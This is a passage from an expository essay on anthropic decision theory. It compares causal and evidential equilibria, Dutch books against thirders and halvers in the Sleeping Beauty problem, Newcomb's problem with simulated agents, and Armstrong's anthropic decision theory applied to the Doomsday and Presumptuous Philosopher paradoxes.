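Both results show that every best plan is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can still be a poor plan. The CDT test is weaker because it checks only whether a small change in the plan would bring a gain, to a first approximation. It therefore also accepts a plan at a local minimum, where small changes make no first-order difference. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 on the highway, for example, driving on with probability ¼ is a CDT equilibrium and also the worst possible plan. Under EDT the same driver considers changing at both exits together, and the only equilibrium is always to drive on.

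Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a plan passes both tests but is not the best. An agent chooses left, centre or right. If it chooses left, it faces the same choice again and doesn't know that it has been there before. Later it may have to choose between X and Y. The payoff is 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, and 1 for choosing right the first time, then Y. Every other outcome has a payoff of 0.

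Suppose the agent plans to choose centre, and X if the second kind of choice ever comes up. This plan wins nothing, but it is a CDT equilibrium because the agent would have to depart from it twice to win the 5. An EDT agent would instead mix left and right equally, which changes both choices and has an expected payoff of ¼ × 5 = 1.25, so the plan is not an EDT equilibrium.

Now suppose the agent plans to choose right and then Y, for a payoff of 1. This plan is an EDT equilibrium, because right is optimal if the agent is going to choose Y, and Y is optimal if it is going to choose right. To get the 1.25, it would have to change its choices at both information sets, but even under EDT it considers only one at a time.

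Every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, because if no change of lottery improves a strategy, no small change does either. The two kinds coincide when there is no absentmindedness, because the agent then reaches each information set at most once in a run and has no second choice there to hold fixed or change. When the problem has only one information set, as the driver's does and Beauty's did before the papers, an EDT equilibrium is a best plan. When there are more, an agent that wants the best plan still has to compare whole plans, and finding even an equilibrium can take a lot of computation.

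A problem with one decision maker always has a best plan, so it always has both kinds of equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's test to games with several players and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that passes it. In the matching game, for instance, tossing a fair coin at every choice passes the test, because the forgetful player can't gain by changing only one of the two picks. Tewolde and colleagues show that a game with several players may have no EDT equilibrium, and that deciding whether it has one is computationally hard.

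### Newcomb's problem and the predictor's simulation

In all these cases the linked choices belong to the same agent at different moments, or to exact copies of it. CDT does worse in *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent following EDT takes only the closed box, and so would anyone who could commit to a plan before the prediction. An agent following CDT takes both, because its choice can no longer change the contents.

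However, the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, in which case the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Several people have suggested this, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how widely the suggestion applies in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the agent gives each possibility credence ½, CDT recommends taking one box. In the simulation this choice causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, and in reality it costs $1,000, so on average it is worth $499,500 more than taking both. At these stakes, CDT recommends one box whenever the agent's credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, provided that the simulated agent cares how much the real one receives.

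Cooper and colleagues then consider a predictor that is right only 75 percent of the time. One can model it as tossing a fair coin. On heads it fills the closed box with probability 1/2, and on tails it simulates the agent and uses the simulated choice to decide whether to fill the box. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, just as Beauty wakes. A thirder gives credence 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halver gives 1/4.

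At the usual stakes, the agent takes one box under CDT with either credence. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead, the two credences lead to different choices. As a plan, taking one box is worth $750,000, and taking both is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. Under CDT with thirding, taking one box gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 and loses 2/3 × $400,000, for a net gain of about $67,000. Multiplying this net gain by 1.5, the average number of choices, gives $100,000, the difference between the two plans. Under CDT with halving, taking one box gains 1/4 × $1,000,000 and loses 3/4 × $400,000, so the agent takes both and does worse than with the one-box plan.

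A predictor, or a person who reasons like the agent, may respond to the agent's strategy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues describe the response by a function F(p), the probability that the other party takes an action when the agent takes it with probability p. A simulation model fits if and only if the other party could produce F(p) by drawing some fixed number of actions from the agent's strategy and reacting to them. This means F has to be a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients.

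Their example is a pair of twins, Dorothea and Theodora, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora chooses twice, and a drug stops her remembering the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora could produce that pattern by simulating Dorothea three times on each occasion, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being a simulation.

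With these credences, Dorothea has three CDT equilibria: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best plan, worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability about 0.36 is the worst plan of all, worth about 1.68. Giving credence to simulations lets a follower of CDT choose the best plan but doesn't guarantee that she will.

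If F is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and their best plans approach the best plan of the original problem. If F is also differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere), the agent doesn't need a simulation model. It can instead weight its credence in being each other party by how strongly that party responds to small changes in the agent's strategy. With these credences, every best plan is a CDT equilibrium, just as in the problems without predictors.

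The method fails for some responses that jump. For example, a predictor's response jumps if it fills the box only when the agent is at least 90 percent likely to take that box alone. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable credences make the best plan a CDT equilibrium. They count credences as reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, thinks its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that never arise. The method also requires the other party to randomise afresh each time it acts.

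Even where the mathematics works, it is debatable whether the agent should believe any of this. A predictor that uses three simulations could run a fourth and ignore it, so several models fit the same predictor equally well. These models give the agent different credences in being a simulation but the same CDT equilibria, which suggests that the credences are partly a device for getting the right sums. The difficulty is greater if the predictor reads the agent's DNA and simulates nothing. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, since it matches the agent's behaviour exactly. Someone who follows CDT for the usual reasons may accept neither this suggestion nor the standard of success. If the predictor took the DNA sample at birth, a CDT planner at any later time would plan to take both boxes, so the best plan that this method recovers is the best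 plan by EDT's standard.

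## Test the choice with bets

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money however things turn out. This is a worse failure than following a plan that earns less than the best one, since such a plan may still earn something. If the bookmaker spreads the bets over time, the book is *diachronic*. A typical book against Beauty is diachronic, with one bet on Sunday and others after she wakes.

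### What the bookmaker may know

A diachronic Dutch book exploits an agent whose credence will change in a way the bookmaker can foresee. A thirder seems vulnerable because her credence in tails is ½ on Sunday and ⅔ when she wakes. Suppose a bookmaker sells her a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 on heads, and another on Monday for 20 that pays 30 on tails. Each price equals what she thinks the ticket is worth when she buys it. She pays 35 in total and gets back 30, so she loses 5 however the coin lands.

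*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) presents this book to show what is wrong with it. The bookmaker has to sell the tails ticket on Monday only. If he also sold one on Tuesday, Beauty would pay 55 in total when the coin lands tails and get back 60. To skip Tuesday, he has to know what day it is, which Beauty does not. If she knows that he comes only on Mondays, she learns the day when he arrives. Her credence in tails then falls to ½, the ticket is worth 15 to her, and she won't pay 20 for it.

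The bookmaker therefore may not use information that the agent lacks. Briggs's version of this rule is that the agent must be willing to take the bets even when she knows the whole betting scheme. Anyone will lose to a bookmaker who sells tickets on rain only when he knows it will stay dry, whether or not their beliefs are coherent. Bets can also be unfair when the bookmaker himself has no extra information. Conitzer notes that the Monday-only book would be just as unfair if the bookmaker had lost track of the days and somebody else kept him away on Tuesday.

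Hitchcock makes the contest fair by having the bookmaker sleep and wake when Beauty does and forget what she forgets. The bookmaker then has to make the same offer at every waking.

### Books against the two losing pairings

Hitchcock's own Dutch book meets this condition and is aimed at the halver who follows CDT. On Sunday she pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on tails. At each waking she pays 10 for a ticket that pays 20 on heads.

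| Hitchcock's book | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Because her credence in heads is ½ on both occasions, she considers every ticket exactly fair. The bookmaker can make her want to buy them by adding a few cents to each payout, which reduces his profit only slightly.

Draper and Pust (2008) raise serious doubts about this argument in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*. According to Conitzer, they reply that a halver who follows EDT avoids the Dutch book because she counts the loss on tails twice. She values the waking bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and turns it down.

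Draper and Pust build a Dutch book that works even if Beauty follows EDT. The bookmaker tells her that it is Monday before offering the later bet, so she has only one purchase to consider. A single halver who learns this has a credence of ⅔ in heads. Suppose that on Sunday she took Hitchcock's bet on tails, and she is now offered a bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. Each bet is fair by her credence when she takes it, but together they lose 5 either way. A double halver refuses the Monday bet because her credence in heads stays at ½.

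Briggs's Dutch book works against a thirder who follows EDT. It reverses Hitchcock's bets, offering a bet on heads on Sunday and a bet on tails at each waking.

| Briggs's book | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +15 | −15 |
| Monday's bet | −20 | +5 |
| Tuesday's bet | asleep | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

When she wakes, she gives heads credence ⅓ and tails ⅔. She expects to lose 20 on heads and to gain 5 twice on tails. The expected loss and gain cancel out, so a few cents are again enough to get her to accept the bet. The next table gives the expected value of each book's waking bet under all four pairings.

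| Pairing | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding with CDT | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Halving with EDT | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Halving with CDT | 0 | −7.50 |
| Thirding with EDT | −10.00 | 0 |

The pairings that priced the coupon correctly refuse both bets. Each of the others falls for one.

### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof that halvers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer constructs a Dutch book for a case in which she doesn't. Beauty wakes on both days and can observe only the colour of her room. One fair coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

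On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin landed on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if that coin landed on opposite. He makes no offer in a grey room. He needs to see only the colour of the room, which Beauty sees too.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
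|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's bet | no offer | +9 | +9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 1 on average, so everybody takes it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. She can rule out the world where a black room is followed by a grey one. Each of the other three worlds has two wakings, one of them in a white room, so thirding, single halving and double halving all give each world a credence of ⅓. Under CDT she values the ticket at ⅔ × 33 = 22, so she won't pay 24 for it.

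Under EDT she also considers what she would do in a black room. The two rooms differ only in colour, so if she buys in the white room, she can expect to buy in the black one. She has credence ⅔ that she is in a world with both rooms, where she gains 9 twice, and credence ⅓ that she is in the world with the grey room, where she loses 24. Her expected gain is ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she buys. She reasons the same way if she wakes in a black room, so she loses 2 for certain.

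As a plan, buying at every opportunity loses ½ × 24 − ½ × 18 = 3 on average. It looks profitable in her calculation at the waking because of a selection effect. Three worlds contain a black room. Buying there gains money in two of them and loses money in the third, where black comes before grey. Seeing white walls rules out that third world, so her calculation leaves out the losing purchase.

An evidential decision theorist could treat choices in the two rooms as unconnected, as with the red and blue papers. Conitzer replies that if we see someone treat the person on their left kindly, we also expect them to treat the person on their right kindly, unless we know of a relevant difference. One could invent a difference, such as a brain scan showing that separate regions make Beauty's decisions in white and black rooms. But the scan could equally well show that the colour has no influence, and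 the Dutch book needs only one such case. The link between the rooms doesn't have to be strong, because the bet looks good to her whenever buying in one room raises her probability of buying in the other by more than a third.

The definition of EDT equilibrium avoids the Dutch book by stipulating that the agent treats its actions at other information sets as fixed. The agent then ignores evidence that should count by EDT's own principles.

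Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss. Two people, White and Black, share a bank account, and each wakes only if the coins produce a room of her colour. They are psychological twins who cannot communicate. If both follow EDT, they are certain to lose 2 on the same bets. Conitzer is more cautious here, because several rational people can do badly together, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, White and Black want exactly the same thing.

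### Correct beliefs and poor totals

A sure loss seems to show that something is wrong with the loser's beliefs or rule. Preferring whichever credence earns more is a further step. The philosopher James Shaw took it in 2013, using a game in which, he argued, thirders do worse than halvers. In Conitzer's retelling, Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and four times if it lands tails. She presses Left or Right at each waking and gets a single payment at the end.

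| Coin and choices | Payment |
|---|---|
| Heads, Left | 400 |
| Heads, Right | 200 |
| Tails, Left every time | 100 |
| Tails, Right every time | 200 |
| Tails, Left on Monday and Right at least once later | 200 |
| Tails, Right on Monday and Left at least once later | 100 |

Shaw forbids randomising and supposes that Beauty is sure she presses the same button at all her other wakings. A thirder gives ⅕ to heads, ⅕ to the tails Monday and ⅗ to the later tails days. If she presses Left at the other wakings, pressing Left now is worth 160 under CDT and pressing Right is worth 180. If she presses Right at the others, Left is worth 180 and Right 200. She therefore presses Right every time and gets 200, although pressing Left every time would average ½ × 400 + ½ × 100 = 250. A halver, who gives ½ to heads, finds Left better in both cases and so averages 250.

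Conitzer's answer is a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, 0 if twice and 100 if three times. Suppose again that she is sure her other two choices match. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from 200 to 300. If both are Right, doing so raises it from 0 to 100. Under CDT she therefore presses Right at every waking and gets 100, when always pressing Left would have given her 200.

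Halvers and thirders agree that each day has credence ⅓, so her credences can't be the problem. Her three selves fail to coordinate, as the driver does when he follows a stable but bad plan. Shaw's thirder also fails to coordinate, so the game can't show that her credence in heads is mistaken.

Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. On heads Beauty plays Three Awakenings, and on tails she gets 100 for each press of Left. With the correct credence of 0.99 in heads, she still presses Right, for an average of 99. If she mistakenly gave heads a credence of 0.01, she would press Left and average 201, but the higher average would not make that credence correct.

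The ban on randomising matters in both games. If Beauty could randomise, her best plan in Shaw's game would be to press Right with a probability of about 0.09, for an average of about 252. In Three Awakenings the best probability would be about 0.15, for an average of about 221. Both plans are CDT equilibria for a thirder, as every best plan is. CDT with thirding therefore forces Beauty into the poor result only when she has to choose between two fixed actions and assumes that her other choices are the same as each other.

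### Additive games

This trouble does not arise in additive games, where a thirder who follows CDT always earns the highest expected total and a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. Conitzer calls a game additive if Beauty's choices never affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and if the difference each choice makes to the payment doesn't depend on what she chooses at other wakings.

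The absentminded driver breaks the first condition, because if he leaves at one exit, he never reaches the next. Three Awakenings breaks the second, because the effect of pressing Right depends on what she does at the other two wakings: it adds 100 if she presses Right at neither or both of them, and subtracts 300 if she presses it at only one. Ordinary bets at fixed stakes meet both conditions, so the usual Dutch books are additive games.

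Conitzer's proof splits the expected total payoff into one term for each waking. Each term is the payoff from the choice made at that waking, multiplied by the ordinary probability of the coin toss that leads to it. Within an information set, a thirder's credences in the wakings are proportional to those same probabilities, so the action that looks best to a thirder at a waking also contributes most to the total. A halfer divides a world's probability among its matching wakings, which gives each of them too little weight in worlds that have many.

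A halver who follows CDT can earn less than a thirder. In one game, Beauty wakes as in the original problem and presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 if the coin fell heads, and Right pays 2 if it fell tails. The halver values Left at 1.50 and Right at 1, so she presses Left and averages 1.50 per experiment. A thirder values Left at 1 and Right at 1.33, so she presses Right and averages 2.

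Conitzer's result implies that nobody can make a Dutch book against a thirder who follows CDT, as long as she knows the betting scheme and her bets don't change her later wakings or the outcomes of other bets. She could decline every bet and lose nothing, so a plan with the highest expected total can't guarantee an overall loss.

EDT has no such guarantee, even for halvers. In another of Conitzer's examples, a three-sided coin lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in room 1 on heads, once in room 2 on tails, and once in each room on edge. At each waking she presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking on edge. Always pressing Left averages 2, and always pressing Right averages 1.33. When she wakes in room 1, she assigns probability ½ each to heads and edge. If she expects to choose alike in both rooms, Left is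 worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 and Right is worth ½ × 4 = 2 under EDT, so she presses Right.

All of these calculations assume that Beauty maximises expected money. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) points out that the whole literature on betting in this problem makes that assumption, which isn't the only sensible one. The Kelly rule, which many gamblers use, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose Beauty stakes a fraction f of her money on tails at even odds whenever she wakes. Her best stake maximises ½ ln(1 − f) + ½ × 2 ln(1 + f), so f = ⅓. The Kelly rule recommends the same stake for a single bet to someone whose credence in tails is ⅔. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into a sum, so the game stays additive if the payoff is log wealth.

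### What a sure loss proves

Dutch book arguments assume that an agent with credence q in a claim will pay up to q for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that, even if this is true, the arguments leave open what kind of problem the prospect of a sure loss is supposed to be.

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, deny the assumption in Beauty's case. They hold that a person who gives a claim credence ½ should accept a bet on it at even odds only under certain conditions, and that Hitchcock overlooks one of them. Suppose a bookmaker offers you even odds on heads with a fair coin, but the rules double your stake whenever the coin lands tails. You should refuse the bet, though you have no reason to change your credence in heads. Hitchcock's waking bet is similar, since Beauty makes it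 once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A halver can say that Beauty refuses the bet because of the stakes, and that her credence in heads is still ½.

Draper and Pust find this criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, but they designed their own Dutch book to avoid such worries. Each of its bets is offered exactly once, however the coin lands. This makes it the cleanest of the books, but it is also the narrowest, because it counts only against single halving. In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees argues more radically that agents who may pass through several of the places they might now be in avoid Dutch books by acting on their betting odds rather than their credences. Rees takes this to suggest that betting odds play the role in rational action that philosophers usually assign to credences.

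A halfer who defends CDT has another reply. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes two people who can each open a box. Each expects to do better by opening it, whatever the other does, yet if both open, they lose 10 on average. Someone who thinks CDT is right about the Prisoner's Dilemma already accepts that rational players can end up worse off than they might have been, and Beauty's wakings may be another such case. This reply helps only those who accept the same result when one person is betting against herself.

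Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, blames the combination of EDT with updated beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes his example of an agent who thinks a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false and checks it on a calculator that errs one time in a hundred. If the calculator shows "true", the agent should surely now bet as if the statement is 99 percent likely to be true.

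But suppose that the universe contains N copies of the agent, each with a calculator, and that the agent wants to maximize their total money. The bet gains 1 if the statement is true and loses 1,000 if it is false. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win 1 each. If it is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and lose 10N in total. An agent who has updated to 99 percent and follows EDT expects a total of 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N, or about 0.88N, and accepts. With the original probability of ½, the expected total is ½ × 0.99N − ½ × 10N, or about −4.5N.

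The first sum counts the calculator's evidence twice, once in the credence and again in the number of copies who see the same answer. Briggs's thirder double-counts in the same way when she raises her credence in tails and then doubles her winnings there. Christiano concludes that an agent following EDT should not update before calculating. Double halving gives the same result if some copies see "true" in either case, because it then leaves the credence in each possibility at ½.

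*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, argues that Briggs's thirder is not really exploitable. On Sunday she has nothing to update on, and she can see that the two bets together lose money. If she can commit herself then, under EDT she should commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing tails is likely enough to make the waking bet worth taking, and having taken Sunday's bet is no reason to refuse it.

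This reply protects an agent who has a planning stage and some way of binding herself, but people in Bostrom's incubator have neither. A thirder who follows CDT doesn't need to bind herself against these bets, which is some reason to prefer combining thirding with CDT. DiGiovanni would not accept this as a reason to change one's beliefs. He thinks an agent should form beliefs by epistemic principles, such as spreading credence evenly over possibilities it can't tell apart, and then act on them. Christiano's remedy would make the right credence in a coin toss depend on the agent's decision theory and on whether it cares about its copies. DiGiovanni considers this bizarre, particularly for someone who isn't certain which decision theory is correct.

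Briggs answers the charge of mixing practical and epistemic reasons by noting that the usual arguments for having degrees of belief obey the probability rules already appeal to practical considerations, such as avoiding sure losses. Anyone who rejects such appeals for Beauty's credence needs a different defence of those rules.

DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update leads to losses, as in Conitzer's rooms and a case with red jackets. In the jacket case, a fair coin decides whether one person out of ten, chosen at random, gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Everyone in red may take a bet that, say, gains 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A double halver in a red jacket keeps credence ½ in heads. If she doubts that the others will choose as she does, or doesn't care about their money, she expects ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 and accepts. But before the jackets are handed out, the policy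 of accepting is worth ½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25 to each person. A thirder in a red jacket has credence 1/11 in heads and refuses.

Thirding with EDT faces a stranger difficulty when the agent can make copies of itself. Suppose an agent cares only about how much money goes to a charity, and has 10 to give. It could instead spend the 10 on a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 100, and arrange for 1,000 copies of itself, in exactly its present state of mind, to be created if the ticket wins. A thirder who expects to do this gives winning a credence of 10.01/11, or about 0.91, because nearly all the moments like this one are in the winning world. It therefore expects the charity to get 91 and buys the ticket, although a 1 percent chance of 100 is worth only 1. Commitment doesn't help, because the agent thinks it is probably already one of the copies. DiGiovanni grants that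 such behaviour is counterintuitive, but treats this as a case of the familiar objection that EDT has agents arrange good news for themselves, and accepts the behaviour for the same reasons as in other cases.

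## Choose without assigning self-locating probabilities

Beauty prices her coupon correctly whether she is a thirder who follows CDT or a halver who follows EDT, so nobody can tell from her purchases which she is. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) therefore leaves out the credence and uses only what thirders and halvers agree on.

### The procedure

For identical agents, the method comes down to four steps:

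1. List the possible worlds and give each its ordinary probability, as an outsider would judge it.
2. Note which choices must coincide.
3. For each option, add up what the common choice yields in each world, by the agent's own standard of value.
4. Weight these totals by the probabilities and take the option with the highest result.

Suppose Beauty is devoted to a cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips, and gives it all her money, so she doesn't mind which of her wakings earns it. Armstrong calls such an agent non-indexical, because she can state her preferences without words like "I" or "now". Heads and tails each have probability ½, and on tails she either buys the coupon at both wakings or refuses it at both. At a price of x, always buying earns 1 − 3x/2 on average, as in the earlier calculation, so she buys at any price below 2/3. She can decide this without assigning probabilities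 to what day it is, or to heads now that she is awake.

### Three principles

Beauty could do this calculation on Sunday. Armstrong still has to explain why she should act on it after waking, and why people who never had a chance to plan in advance should reason the same way. He uses three principles, starting with the one he finds most intuitive.

Under *anthropic diachronic consistency*, an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self won't remember the commitment or will want something different. On Sunday, Beauty can put money in escrow, make a public promise or simply resolve to be consistent. She will remember this at both wakings, but by Tuesday she will have forgotten any promise she made on Monday. In the standard story, this principle alone is enough to derive the 2/3 price for an agent devoted to a cause.

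Nobody in Bostrom's incubator can commit to a plan beforehand, so Armstrong adds a principle he calls *irrelevant outside details*. Under this principle, identical agents facing the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, decide alike however the situation came about. The people in the incubator face the same choices as a woman who made a plan on Sunday and was then either duplicated or left single. She and any copy of her pay up to 2/3, so the people in the incubator do too. To defend the principle, Armstrong imagines a Beauty who has also forgotten her life before Monday, though not her preferences or how to reason. Someone offers to sell her those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. She shouldn't pay, because they wouldn't help her.

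A thirder who follows EDT, for example, cannot accept this principle. On Sunday she would commit to paying at most 2/3, but with no earlier plan she would pay up to 4/5, so her limit depends on whether she had a chance to commit beforehand. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* endorses that difference.

Armstrong needs the principle of *irrelevant inside details* only for selfish copies, who want different things and so can't be bound by a shared plan. Under this principle, agents should decide alike in two situations that offer the same possible combinations of linked choices, if each combination gives each agent the same payoff in both. This lets him carry over results from agents who care about their copies to agents who don't. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object, because the idea of linked choices "seems to implicitly lock in an evidential decision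 theory". He responds by treating the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to keep. But a causal decision theorist can agree and still break the deal, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For selfish agents, the argument therefore rests on an assumption close to the one that divides causal from evidential decision theory.

### Agents who are not identical

Identical copies know that they will choose alike, but other agents may not, so Armstrong generalises the second step. A *linking* is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and it is *self-confirming* if, when both believe it, their decisions make it true. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who believe "we will choose alike" compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so both cooperate and the belief turns out true. If they believe "we will choose differently", each wants to be the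 one who defects, so both defect and the belief is false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then chooses the option with the highest expected payoff given that linking.

In Armstrong's example, two Beauties devoted to the same cause may differ slightly in how much they value a coupon. Each has an even chance of liking its colour, and if she does, it is worth 0.05 more to her. If they expect to decide alike, both want to buy below a price of 2/3 and neither does above about 0.72, so at those prices they do decide alike. At 0.68, the same expectation would lead one who liked the colour to expect a gain of 0.03 from buying and one who didn't to expect a loss of 0.02, so they might choose differently. If neither links her decision to the other's, each judges a single coupon with an even chance of paying 1, and both refuse it at that price.

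Armstrong admits the extension is incomplete. Identical agents who follow the same strategy can't gain at each other's expense, but agents who differ may have several self-confirming linkings available, each favouring a different side. They would have to negotiate which one to use, and they may have no way to communicate. Armstrong says ADT needs a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide the gains, then assumes one exists. He presents ADT as a way for agents to secure gains they would otherwise miss, not as the ideal decision theory.

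### Two paradoxes restated as bets

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to thirding, and Armstrong (2021) quotes the story in *Anthropics*. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two equally plausible candidates. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is a trillion times more likely.

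Thirding supports this only if the larger universe also contains more people in the philosopher's exact position. Suppose, then, that there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion in the larger, all choosing alike. Each can take a bet that wins 1 if the universe is the larger one and loses L if it is the smaller. If they care about the total winnings of all the philosophers, accepting is worth

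½ × 1,000,000,000,000 − ½ × L,

so they accept for any L below a trillion. If each cares only about his own winnings, then on one of the two readings of selfishness that Armstrong distinguishes, accepting is worth ½ − ½L, and they bet at even odds.

Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox, because the altruistic philosopher isn't sure which universe he is in and is only betting on the one where a win counts a trillion times over. But suppose the physicists run their experiment, which gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and it favours the smaller universe. The altruists will still risk up to about a million to win 1, because they multiply the one-in-a-million chance by a trillion winnings. Armstrong gives a better explanation of this behaviour, but the altruists still bet as the philosopher did, which will not satisfy anyone who found it absurd to ignore the experiment.

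The Doomsday argument is a paradox for single halving. Suppose humanity has a ½ chance of surviving some danger, and will total 2 trillion people if it survives and 200 billion if it doesn't. You know your birth rank, and both futures include someone with that rank. Single halving divides each future's weight by its population, which is ten times larger if humanity survives, so your credence in survival drops from ½ to 1/11. Thirding leaves it at ½, because exactly one person has your rank in each future.

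To turn this into a decision, Armstrong offers a choice between a coupon that pays 1 if humanity survives and one that pays 1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs, such as a fair coin landing heads. An agent who adds up everyone's welfare is indifferent between them. An agent who cares about average welfare divides each payment by the number of people who ever live, so a payment counts for ten times as much if humanity dies out early. With these numbers, she values the coin coupon 5.5 times as much as the survival coupon. She values a certain payment of 1 11 times as much as the survival coupon, so she values that coupon as if survival had a probability of 1/11, which is the single halver's credence.

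Armstrong concludes that she isn't afraid of doom, and that her choice is a quirk of caring about averages. He treats a related puzzle the same way in *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*. A future world government, hoping to prevent painful but non-fatal gamma-ray bursts, resolves to create vast numbers of people if any occur. Under single halving, the resolution makes the bursts less likely, even though it has no apparent way to affect them. A government that cares about average welfare has an ordinary reason to adopt this policy, because the new people would lower the average pain.

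A commenter on that essay objects that the original Doomsday argument is a Bayesian update on one's birth rank and doesn't depend on a preference for average or total welfare. The objection is sound. Armstrong has found a preference that leads people to bet as if they believed in an early doom, but someone with different preferences can't tell from this whether the belief is justified.

### Ten people and a coin

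A forum user called Psy-Kosh devised a problem with the same structure but no copies or memory loss. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a version in which ten people who all care about the same charity sit in separate rooms. The organiser tosses a fair coin and picks one person at random to be a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine people if it lands tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider. The deciders then say "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates as follows.

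| Deciders' answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, yea would be worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550 and nay would be worth $700, so they would choose nay. Suppose you then learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 if the coin landed tails and 1/10 if it landed heads, so your credence in tails should rise to 9/10. Yea then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, so you want to abandon the plan.

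Halvers and thirders have no reason to disagree here, since you have learned an ordinary fact about a particular person. The $910 figure is misleading because it leaves out the non-deciders. A non-decider has credence 9/10 in heads, and so expects only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190 if the deciders say yea. Each person is equally likely to be a decider or a non-decider, so the overall expectation is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. One commenter points out that the deciders as a group learn nothing from being told their role, because there were going to be deciders whichever way the coin fell.

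Another commenter suggests dividing the donation by the number of deciders responsible for it. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and nay $140, the same ratio as 550 to 700. CDT also keeps the plan to say nay stable, without changing the credences. If you expect any other deciders to say nay, saying yea is worth only $10, because on tails you would cause a disagreement. But if you expect them to say yea, you should say yea too, so CDT also allows the worse plan, though only EDT with the updated credence recommends it.

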